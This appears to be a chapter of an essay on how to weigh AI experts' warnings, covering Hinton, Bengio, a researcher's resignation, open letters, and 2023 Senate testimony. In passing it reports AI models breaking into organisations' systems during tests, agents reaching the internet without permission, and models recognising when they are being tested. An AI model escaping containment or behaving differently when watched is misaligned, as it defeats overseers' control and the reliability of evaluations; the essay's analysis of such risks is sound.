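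A personal sacrifice makes it more likely that a speaker believes what she says, but it is almost no evidence that her beliefs are true. The American preacher Harold Camping wrongly expected the Day of Judgment on 21 May 2011, and some of his followers, who were obviously sincere, gave up their jobs or spent their savings shortly before that date.

The likelihood ratio makes the limit exact. Let B be the fact that the speaker believes H. If she warns only when she believes it, then hearing her warning is worth just as much as reading her mind, and the ratio is

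P(B | H) / P(B | not H).

If there is some chance that she would warn without believing it, the ratio moves closer to 1. So proof of sincerity can make a warning as strong as the underlying belief is as evidence, but no stronger. The minister in the earlier example thought Hinton twice as likely to believe H if it was true as if it was false. Complete certainty that he means what he says would raise her probability for H from 10% to 18%, and no sacrifice of his could raise it to 47%. The employee's ratio of 8 assumes that she is at least eight times as likely to believe in the danger if it is real as if it is not. That depends on what she knows and how well she reasons, which a listener can't judge from her shares and has to assess by other means.

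### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it paid US$44 million for the small company he had set up with two of his students. When he left in May 2023, *The New York Times* reported that he wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI and that part of him regretted his life's work. He then wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how his words affected Google, not to criticise the company, as he thought the article implied. He added that Google had acted very responsibly. He told the BBC that he had also left because he was 75 and it was time to retire.

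Hinton probably lost little money by leaving Google in May 2023, since he was past the usual retirement age and had sold his company ten years before. Leaving removed a reason to soften his public statements, because an employee has to choose his words when he discusses the dangers of his employer's main technology. His kind remarks about Google also make it hard to explain his warnings as the revenge of a disappointed employee.

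Hinton's 2023 warning harmed his legacy more than his other interests. He had spent about half a century arguing that neural networks would work, so people would expect him to think well of the result. The warning was doubly surprising because it went against this expected knowledge bias as well as his own interest, which helps to explain why it spread so widely.

Such warnings become less surprising with repetition, though, and by now everybody expects them from Hinton. In a BBC interview in September 2026 he called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate" of the chance of human extinction, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). A reassuring remark from him would have been much bigger news. The most informative thing he did was to change his mind, and a listener should count that only once, however many interviews follow.

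### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio has given an unflattering account of himself, though he gave up no job to speak out. *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), an open letter that the newsletter *Transformer* published on 8 October, addresses the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He writes that for a long time he played down colleagues' arguments that AI was unsafe, because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this "the trap of motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to carry on. He told himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would find the fixes in time. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended this. It showed him that the field was much further along than he had assumed, with systems nobody knew how to control, and he thought of his children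 and grandchildren.

Few eminent scientists admit in public that they fooled themselves for years about their own subject, so Bengio's admission is some evidence of his honesty. If his earlier calm came from wishful thinking, then the calm of AI researchers before 2023 was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed at the time. The same could be true of researchers who remain calm today.

Bengio's admission that his work once biased his beliefs also raises doubts about his current views. His work could bias him again, and since 2025 that work has been at LawZero, the non-profit he founded. Knowing about a past bias does little to prevent a new one. His account explains why he resisted the evidence before 2022, but listeners have to examine the evidence themselves to decide whether he has judged it correctly since.

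In the rest of the letter, Bengio asks staff at the frontier companies to consider leaving. He grants that they have real reasons to stay, since insiders have information and resources that the public lacks, but he thinks those reasons no longer suffice. He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the main goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the claim that America has to win the race against China, and each company's claim that it alone can be trusted to win. He does not expect governments to regulate in time either. He then turns to LawZero, which he says lacks time "and people like you".

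Bengio's appeal is also a recruitment notice for LawZero, so he stands to gain if readers take his advice. It can still be sincere, since a person who thought LawZero offered the best hope would want good people to join it. The argument about the race can be separated from the offer of work, because it would apply equally to a researcher who left for a university or a government agency.

Other people with the same fear have drawn the opposite conclusion. Semafor reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to be made safe, now sees a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. He said this when he announced that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit. If the most worried people all leave, only those who worry least will be left to train the models, and Bengio has to persuade his letter's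 readers that this would be better than the current situation. Christiano's choice also shows that some people who stay at a laboratory may be just as concerned.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Few people outside the industry had heard of Coxon, who is not a laureate, before he announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI and thought that neither they nor their competitors were developing AI responsibly. In the post, he claimed that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt". The post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

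Coxon's sacrifice is easier to specify than Hinton's. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, reports that Anthropic employees have to stay six months before their equity begins to vest. Coxon left after four months, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Other researchers had resigned over safety before him, but after years of work and presumably with vested shares.

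Giving up shares is a smaller sacrifice for somebody who thinks the company may help to end the world than for somebody who expects it to prosper, which makes it a good signal of sincere fear. Somebody who was only pretending to be afraid would be giving up shares he believed to be valuable, when he could have had them by waiting two months.

Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, so a general collapse of confidence in AI would cost him money. He criticised OpenAI as well as its rival, which counts against the suspicion that he hoped to hurt a competitor of a company he partly owns. His overnight fame is a stronger reason to suspect self-interest, since he may value it, but it also brought attacks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, describes false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and an attempt, without real evidence, to paint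 him as a Democratic operative.

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, defends Coxon against these attacks but argues that his authority is limited. According to Marcus, Coxon spent about three years inside two leading companies and can testify to what people there think. But he has no special knowledge of how the world beyond the technology works, and so no particular authority on whether AI could exterminate humanity. Marcus finds that part of the case weak no matter who makes it. Even if a superintelligent machine had hostile aims, he says, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every last person.

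This is the right way to divide the testimony, and Coxon soon had support for the part about his colleagues' beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment being the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports his admission that the company has no plan yet. Marcus quotes him more exactly, as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Coxon's period ends sooner, in 2030, so Hubinger's estimate supports Coxon's fear more than his timeline.

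In the terms of the pollution experiment, Hubinger's reply went against the reporting bias expected of a manager, who would normally avoid telling 37 million viewers that his employer has no solution to its central safety problem. But it fit the knowledge bias expected of a safety researcher, since people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose that job. A listener can be almost sure that he means it and still wonder whether he would hold the post if the same evidence had not worried him.

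Coxon also told Mills that current models know when someone is testing them and think about it, and that people who work with them see this every day. His position inside the companies matters a great deal here, because he saw the systems at work and other people can check the claim. He had no misconduct to report, however. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but worried about what pressure to race would lead it to do later. This concession weakens his case as an exposé but makes him a more believable witness, since someone who wanted to damage Anthropic would have been tempted to leave it out.

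In his letter, Bengio highlights another observation that Coxon made in an interview with *Time*. Coxon described near-resignation at the laboratories, where people accept that the race is happening and try to do their own part as safely as they can. If that is accurate, the fact that most employees stay is poor evidence that they feel safe.

### What warners gain

A warning can go against the speaker's interest at first and benefit them later. The clearest example is Bengio's organisation, LawZero, which started in 2025 with about US$30 million from donors that included Schmidt Sciences, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute (the non-profit behind the 2023 letter asking for a pause) and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero received CAN$300 million (US$216 million)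 from the governments of Canada and Germany in September 2026. Bengio writes of a plan to secure billions more.

The money pays for research and does not make Bengio rich. A scientist of his standing could almost certainly have earned far more from a frontier company. But a budget of this size brings staff, influence and a reason to keep going, and governments are unlikely to go on paying for protection against a danger that has passed. The warnings he gave before LawZero existed still count as against his interest, but his latest ones do not clearly count, because he has moved some way from the position of the employee in the example towards that of the salesman. The most cheerful sentence in his letter, which says that his confidence in getting to AI that people can control has never been higher, deserves the most caution because it is a founder's opinion of his own project.

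Marcus says that people who predict doom are very good at getting publicity and have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars, but haven't produced a working solution to the core problem. He says AI companies have benefited most, because each time somebody announces that AI will kill everyone, investors conclude that it must be immensely powerful and put in billions more.

His claim about investors concerns the effect of the warnings, so it can be true even if everyone giving them is sincere. If he is right, Hinton and Bengio have a practical reason to change what they say, perhaps by talking more about concrete failures and less about extinction. But the effect on investors doesn't affect whether the warnings are true. The claim is also hard to test, because investors had many other reasons to invest in AI, including products that hundreds of millions of people were using.

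### Warnings from company leaders

Warnings draw the most suspicion when the speaker runs an AI company. Bengio says that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches very similar to his own at the Security Council in September 2026. Amodei has also proposed that the industry slow down. But Bengio writes that the two have often spoken of the risk and have not done enough about it.

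Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, places this suspicion in a longer history of industry tactics. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence about smoking with calls for more research. Many industries copied them. He argues that AI executives found a new method. By talking about enormous future dangers, they make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggest that only the makers of such powerful systems can handle them. As evidence, he notes that the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023, including Elon Musk, did not observe it themselves. That September, von der Leyen repeated the industry leaders' language about extinction and, seconds later, praised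 the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

These events fit his theory, but they also fit the theory that the executives were frightened and unwilling to stop alone. Kayser-Bril concedes that a secret agreement is unlikely and that the executives more probably noticed how well the story worked. The final AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is also a difficulty for his theory, because it places special duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, the same companies that were supposedly using talk of catastrophe to escape regulation. He also observes that the nuclear industry, whose product really can cause catastrophes, always played down the danger, and he takes the contrast as a sign of how cunning AI executives are. But since companies don't normally advertise their products as deadly,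 one could equally conclude that some of those that do may mean it.

A related suspicion is that the companies want rules that suit them. Licences and compulsory tests cost a large firm little and can ruin a small one. In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying on a massive scale, and said that if the campaign of fear succeeded, a few companies would control AI. He thought Hinton and Bengio were giving the lobbyists ammunition, but did not accuse them of lobbying themselves. An executive who supports a licence that only his company can afford is in the salesman's position, and his warning should move a listener from 10% to perhaps 13%.

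Three years later, LeCun's view looks rather different. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun dismissed the warnings as bad marketing in an interview with *Fortune*. If he is right, the executives are damaging their own business, and their warnings are better evidence of what they believe than Kayser-Bril allows. LeCun seems to accept that the warnings are sincere, since calling Amodei "deluded" implies that Amodei believes what he says.

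Coxon's post also offers evidence against the marketing theory. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear. Someone using doom as advertising would be more dramatic in public than in private. Coxon is only one witness, but a former insider can know this kind of thing. On balance, the marketing theory seems to explain some of the timing and tone of what company leaders say, but to explain poorly why they believe it.

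LeCun also complains about effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often rank AI among the greatest dangers. Constantin quotes him as saying that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". LeCun pointed out that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that helped to start LawZero. Her brother Dario denies being an effective altruist. This is an accusation of knowledge bias, suggesting that friends, relatives and colleagues with shared assumptions have convinced one another, and giving up a job or share options does not rebut it. It applies much better to people who entered the field because they already feared AI than to Hinton and Bengio, who spent decades not worrying.

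### LeCun's interests

LeCun's own position deserves the same scrutiny. While he worked at Meta, the company was building large AI models and releasing many of them for free download, and the stricter licensing proposals would have hurt it. People would therefore expect Meta's chief AI scientist to say that AI posed no threat to humanity.

He has since left, but his new company gives him a different stake. Constantin describes AMI Labs as a Paris firm that builds world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change) for industry. Investors are more likely to pay for this approach if they agree with LeCun that today's language models have serious limits. He also gives those limits as a reason not to fear the models. He told *Fortune* that he had no concerns about the recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, which he blamed on leaky test environments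 and poor human oversight.

LeCun's best defence resembles Bengio's. He played down the danger while he worked for Meta and continued to do so after he left, so his employer probably didn't dictate the opinion. But he has made no sacrifice for it. His reassurances have always suited whoever was paying him and have never gone against what listeners expected him to say.

A listener who thinks this makes LeCun's view suspect should give his reassurance very little weight, but should not treat it as evidence that the danger is real. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a scientist in his position would call AI safe with a probability of 0.9 if it were safe and 0.8 if it were not. His reassurance should then lower the listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to about 9%. The listener still has to look at LeCun's arguments to find out whether he is right.

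## Open letters and the weight of many signatures

A minister who can't judge LeCun's arguments may instead count the experts who disagree with him. Since March 2023, campaigners and scientists have published a series of open letters, short statements and joint papers, some with about twenty names and others with more than 30,000. Hinton or Bengio usually appears near the top of the list, and the names below his give the impression that he speaks for his field.

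### From a six-month pause to 22 words

The Future of Life Institute organised the March 2023 letter, which called for a pause of at least six months and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories refused. Anyone could sign on the institute's website. Pranksters soon added the names of people who had never agreed to sign, including LeCun, and the institute had to hold back new signatures while its staff checked them. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but the total is weak evidence of expert opinion because signing required no expertise.

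The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* two months later. The statement calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" and proposes no specific measures. Its brevity gave cautious signatories little to object to, which helps explain why the heads of the leading laboratories could sign it.

The Center wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A belief is common knowledge when the people who hold it also know that the others hold it, and know that the others know. Researchers who worried about extinction in 2022 might have kept quiet for fear of sounding like cranks. Once they had seen Hinton's name on the list, and knew that everyone else had seen it, speaking up became much easier. A letter can achieve this even if its signatures are poor evidence about the danger, because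 it makes public what experts think.

The Center sorted its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Bill Gates, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, an Apollo astronaut and the musician Grimes are all in the second group, so a careful reader can set them aside. The sorting is rough, and the AI scientists include a director of marketing science at Meta. The Turing Award winners Joseph Sifakis and Martin Hellman are reasonably listed as notable figures, since they won for work in other branches of computing.

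### Chinese signatories and a paper in *Science*

The International Dialogues on AI Safety instead bring together a small group of senior scientists from China and the West, who talk for a few days and then sign a joint statement. They have met near Oxford, in Beijing, in Venice and in Shanghai. The Venice statement of September 2024 warned that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for everyone. According to Fortune (2024), the scientists wanted each country to have an authority that responds to AI incidents, and wanted these authorities to cooperate and eventually come under an international body. *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* describes the Shanghai meeting, which dealt with growing evidence that AI systems deceive people.

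These statements have few signatures, but Yao and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, both signed in Venice. Their signatures help counter a frequent objection to limits, that China would never accept them, in a way that thousands of Canadian professors' signatures could not. Neither signatory can commit the Chinese government to anything, but their support makes it harder to claim that only Westerners worry about losing control of AI. Chinese and Western scientists also have different employers, funders and governments, so their agreement should count for more than agreement within one country. Some of that advantage is lost when they spend several days together working out what to sign, because their judgments are then less independent.

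Yao and 24 others also wrote a paper that appeared in *Science* in May 2024, after an earlier version had circulated the previous October. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) made much more detailed demands than any of the letters. It called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and on regulators to give outside auditors thorough access to models from the start of development. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system stays within acceptable limits. Governments would prepare to license the most capable systems and, if necessary, to halt their development.

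The paper's cleverest proposal is for rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve can support the same rule, because sceptics expect it never to apply. This is a better way to get agreement than leaving the demand out.

Bengio and colleagues call their work a "short consensus paper", but in the same abstract they admit "a lack of consensus" about how the risks arise and how to manage them. The consensus is therefore among the 25 authors. The University of Oxford's press release (2024) gave editors a list of notable co-authors, which began with Hinton and described him as the world's most-cited computer scientist. The authors also included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Kahneman's work on how people misjudge risk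 is relevant, but it doesn't make him an authority on how AI systems behave.

A joint paper has one clear advantage over a letter because it contains arguments, so a critic can look up the references and dispute a particular step. Critics can do little about a list of names except collect signatures for an opposing one.

### Red lines and superintelligence

In September 2025, some 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that no country would permit. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* mentions former presidents and ministers among the signatories, and gives self-replication without human intervention as an example of a forbidden behaviour. The signatories set a deadline of the end of 2026 but left the next steps open, suggesting that countries could draft red lines, scientists could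 publish standards for checking them, and a binding treaty could follow. In September 2026 the United States was still rejecting international controls, so governments will almost certainly miss the deadline.

A month after the red-lines call, the Future of Life Institute released a statement on superintelligence. The statement, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 1,500 people had signed when BetaKit published *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. They included Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry.

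Bannon and Rice have no special knowledge of machine learning, and the institute presumably did not recruit them for it. A politician can see from their names that she could support a prohibition without breaking with her own political side. Such political support is useful to a campaign, but it is different from scientific agreement, and readers easily confuse the two when Bengio's name is on the same list.

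### Two documents from autumn 2026

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a paper through a programme on AI policy at the University of Cambridge. They warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months or less. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) names Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark among the authors. All wrote in a personal capacity.

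Pachocki and Clark can see AI research being automated inside their own companies, which Hinton and Bengio can only read about. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites figures from Anthropic. AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Extending such trends, the paper tentatively suggests that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. Its summary describes the evidence that automating AI research would set off an intelligence explosion as "preliminary".

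The Anthropic figures are much better evidence than another signature would be, though a company has some interest in looking advanced. They bear most directly on how much work AI already does. The authors still have to argue that the work would speed up without limit once people drop out of it, and that people would then lose control.

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, dated 13 October 2026 and signed by 420 people, made a narrower case. It asked developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from the internet at first. It also called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a record of failures, which would eventually become public. By then, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was not the only such incident. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) reports that Anthropic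 and Google had each disclosed hacks of three organisations by their models during tests, and Meta a hack of one.

The letter's wording allows a signatory to believe either that the break-ins happened because the models' goals were not the ones their developers intended or that they happened because the companies neglected ordinary security. The letter doesn't mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down, although the Center for AI Safety had argued in its newsletter *AISN #78* that models would probably keep escaping unless development slowed, because computer security would take years to catch up.

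Many of the signatories, such as Dan Boneh of Stanford and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon, are specialists in computer security. They study how to keep untrusted software in a sealed environment, so this letter's demand matches its signatories' expertise more closely than any other letter's does. For the same reason, the letter lends little support to Hinton's larger fears, and its 420 signatures do not amount to 420 endorsements of the view that AI may escape human control for good. LeCun did not sign, even though he blames the incidents on poor engineering, according to Reuters's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

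| Document | Organiser | Signatories | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Anyone; over 30,000 | Six months without training systems beyond GPT-4 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Scientists and public figures, listed separately | Treat extinction risk as a global priority |
| Dialogue statements, 2023–2025 | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Invited Chinese and Western participants | National authorities, then an international body (Venice) |
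| *Science* paper, May 2024 | The authors | 25 co-authors | A third of research budgets for safety; audits, safety cases, licensing |
| Red-lines call, September 2025 | A group of non-profits | About 200 experts and politicians | International red lines by the end of 2026 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Anyone; over 1,500 in the first days | Prohibition until scientists and the public agree |
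| Intelligence explosion paper, September 2026 | A Cambridge University programme | Over 20 co-authors, some from AI companies | Government preparation for automated AI research |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | Academics in AI and security | 420 scientists, with title, institution and country | Isolation of dangerous models; an international register of failures |

### What 400 signatures are worth

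Goldman's point about the guru and his followers applies with more force to a list of 400. Statisticians have a simple formula for how much such dependence takes away. Suppose that each of *n* experts estimates the same quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, one expert's mistake is no guide to another's. If *r* is 1, they all make the same mistake. The average of their estimates is then as reliable as the average of

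n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

fully independent experts. The reason is that averaging cancels out the mistakes people make separately, but does nothing about the mistakes they share.

With 400 signatories and a correlation of 0.2, the result is 400 / (1 + 399 × 0.2) = 400 / 80.8, or about five independent opinions. More names would hardly help, because the formula can never give more than 1/*r*, which is five here. The *Science* paper, with 25 authors, would already count as 4.3 independent opinions. If the correlation were 0.05, the 400 signatories would count as about 19. An organiser who wants to give a minister better evidence would therefore gain more from signatories with different training and sources of information than from a larger total.

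Nobody has measured the correlation among AI researchers, and 0.2 is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to think the correlation is well above zero. Researchers read the same papers and often trained with the same people. The same names also recur across documents. At least 14 of the 25 people who wrote the *Science* paper had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), another international report on AI safety, lists a steering committee of 14. Seven of them, including Bengio, Russell and Yao, co-wrote the *Science* paper, as did Mindermann. A minister who receives all three documents has heard from many of the same people three times.

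The October 2026 letter probably does better, since it drew on two professions and 34 countries, but personal networks still shaped it. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Riehl that he and others drafted it after talking to people in both AI and security. Nearly 70 of the signatories, about one in six, were Canadian, far more than Canada's share of the world's computer scientists.

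Five independent opinions could still matter a great deal. Suppose the minister gives a 10% chance to the claim that AI could escape human control, and an expert would endorse the claim with a probability of 0.6 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. Each independent endorsement then doubles the odds, so five multiply them by 32 and raise her estimate to 78%.

But that figure is right only if she asked five experts and all five agreed. A letter lists only the people who said yes. If the organisers had asked ten independent experts and five had rejected the claim, each rejection would multiply her odds by 0.4/0.7. The ten answers together would leave her at about 18%, almost the same as after a single endorsement.

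A list of signatures doesn't show how many people opposed the letter. Sutton told Brownell (2023), in *Doom, Inc*, that Bengio had asked him to sign the pause letter and that he had refused outright. He guessed that nobody asked him about the extinction statement because his answer was obvious. Organisers have no reason to approach known opponents. A missing name doesn't necessarily mean opposition either, since the person may not have heard of the letter or may have disliked its wording. A survey that puts the same question to a random sample of researchers is a much better guide to how far they agree.

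### Why people signed

Someone may sign an open letter without believing its most striking sentence. Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, signed the pause letter because he was worried about jobs and about companies taking people's data without consent. He thought the idea of AI wiping out humanity had little basis in science, so anyone who treated every signature as a sign of belief in existential risk would have misread his.

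For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signatories of the pause letter about their motives and found that he was fairly typical. Few were mainly afraid of human extinction. More worried about how fast companies were racing to release new models, and many doubted that a six-month pause would ever happen but signed to draw attention to the problem. The interviews show that people signed the same letter out of quite different fears, but the sample was small and consisted of people willing to talk, so it can't show what share of the 30,000 held each view.

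The extinction statement is less open to this problem, because it is a single sentence and anyone who signed it presumably knew it was about extinction. When the invitation reached Brena in May 2023, he thought about it and declined. A short text therefore shows more clearly what its signatories believe about the danger, but a government can learn almost nothing from it about what they want done.

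### The part played by campaign groups

The invitation that Brena declined came from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Tegmark was asking him to sign partly because others had signed, and appeals like this make signers' opinions less independent. Brownell describes the letters as part of a coordinated, well-funded effort to convince lawmakers and the public that AI threatens humanity's existence. Both the institute and the Center for AI Safety had received money from Open Philanthropy. Sutton also saw a deliberate attempt to change which opinions people consider respectable.

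The institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, replied that it had taken nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and had told its contacts about the Center's statement because the two organisations shared a goal. Bengio said he belonged to neither and was not an effective altruist.

The organisers were fairly open about their intention. Tegmark wrote in his email that it was essential to "mainstream and legitimize debate" about the most severe risks. Every open letter needs someone to write and circulate it, and the scientists who signed were free to refuse, as Brena and Sutton did, so the coordination does not suggest that Hinton or Bengio was insincere. It does make the signatures more likely to be correlated, which makes the total weaker evidence than the same number of independent signatures. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University described a more lasting influence, telling Brownell that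 plentiful money from effective altruist groups was probably affecting what junior researchers chose to study. If he is right, some of the agreement comes from who could afford to enter the field.

### Vague demands

Critics can also object that the short statements commit nobody to anything. An executive can call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority and still order a larger training run. The organisers of the red-lines call could point out, as CoinGeek reports, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had red lines of a kind in their own safety policies. That makes the idea look practical, but it also leaves unclear what a company would have to change.

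Russell defended the superintelligence statement against the opposite charge, that it went too far. In a comment quoted by The Decoder, he said it was not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense" but merely a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The statement is stricter than that. It calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only with broad scientific agreement and enough public support, but it doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or how much public support was enough. A government acting on the statement would have to settle both points. Winners of the same Turing Award are on opposite sides, so scientists might not reach broad agreement for decades.

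### Whether the letters changed anything

No laboratory paused for six months in 2023, so the pause letter failed by its own standard. Its defenders say it changed the public conversation. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian AI safety group, told Brownell that the letters had played a huge part in bringing a niche subject to public attention. By September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the language of the extinction statement.

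It is hard to establish how much of this the letters caused. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 two weeks before the pause letter appeared. Hinton left Google in the weeks between that letter and the extinction statement. Any of these events could have put AI risk on the front pages.

In the headlines, journalists treated the letters as a story about Hinton and Bengio, although the long list of signatories was supposed to show that the two men were not alone. When the Cambridge paper came out, Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, attributed the warning to "AI pioneers", and the headline on Riehl's article described Hinton and Bengio as joining 400 scientists.

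Brena worried, as many critics do, that talk of extinction would distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments that showed news headlines to a total of 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. The objection therefore looks weak when applied to the public, though the participants read headlines rather than open letters. Distraction could still occur in legislatures, which have limited time to divide among issues.

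By 2026 open letters had become an ordinary tool of AI politics, as the rival letters about California's SB 1047 had suggested they would. In July, SiliconANGLE (2026) counted three within about a week: a statement from economists who wanted stronger regulation, an appeal from Nvidia and other large firms against any ban on open-source models, and a public letter from AI researchers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the people behind the researchers' letter, told Fortune (2026) that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with outside support, if necessary. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes a September request from more than 100 experts for independent oversight of AI companies. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures become less newsworthy with each letter, and BetaKit had already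 introduced the superintelligence statement as "yet another open letter" in 2025.

OpenAI eventually paused the training of its most capable models. According to Stan, it did so after about 1,200 of its own agents had reached the internet without permission, which suggests that the accident influenced the company more than three years of open letters had.

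## Testimony to legislatures and the UN Security Council

Scientists who testify have an advantage over those who sign open letters, because a public official has asked to hear them. But the official also chooses whom to invite, so an invitation partly reflects what that official already believes. A chair who wants a law on AI risk is more likely to invite Bengio than LeCun.

### What would show that testimony mattered

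A scientist's testimony can influence legislation only through several steps. An official who controls an agenda invites the scientist, other officials ask questions, the scientist makes a proposal, staff turn some of it into text, and a majority has to vote for that text. Thanks and headlines come early in this process and are weak evidence of influence, because politicians praise nearly every witness. Suppose a senator would praise Bengio's testimony nine times in ten if it had changed her mind and eight times in ten if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so her praise is almost no evidence that the testimony changed her mind.

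A distinctive clause in a bill is much better evidence if it appears after a scientist proposed it and nobody else had. A legislator's vote against her party or her donors is also much better evidence if she gives the testimony as her reason. Comparing meetings of the same body that heard different scientists, or the same scientist in different years, also helps. If the governments in the room take the same positions each time, the testimony probably doesn't determine those positions.

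### The Senate hearing of July 2023

On 25 July 2023 a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee heard testimony from Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei. Its chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had been holding hearings on AI since May. Blumenthal said he wanted this one to lay the groundwork for legislation.

Bengio told the senators that he used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. The shorter timeline worried him most, because regulators and international bodies would probably need more than five years to prepare. He asked for national and international regulation, much more research on safety, and research on defences against rogue AI systems, which several highly secure laboratories would carry out under multilateral oversight.

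Russell's proposals were closer to draft legislation. He called for an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a machine, and a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill human beings. He also wanted systems to have an off switch that operators must use if a system copies itself or breaks into other computers, and he wanted companies to have to withdraw products that break the rules. In 2026, OpenAI's models did break into other computers, which may have sounded far-fetched when Russell raised the possibility in 2023.

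Six weeks after the hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for a law under which an independent body would license developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models. Bengio and Russell both favoured strong regulation of this kind, but Sam Altman had asked the same subcommittee for a licensing agency in May, so the idea can't be credited to them. The framework also gave people a right to be told that they are interacting with AI, as Russell had urged, though California already had a law against undisclosed bots well before that. Its phrase "safety brakes" resembles Russell's off switch, but Microsoft had been using the phrase since May. The framework did not include Bengio's most distinctive idea, the secure laboratories.

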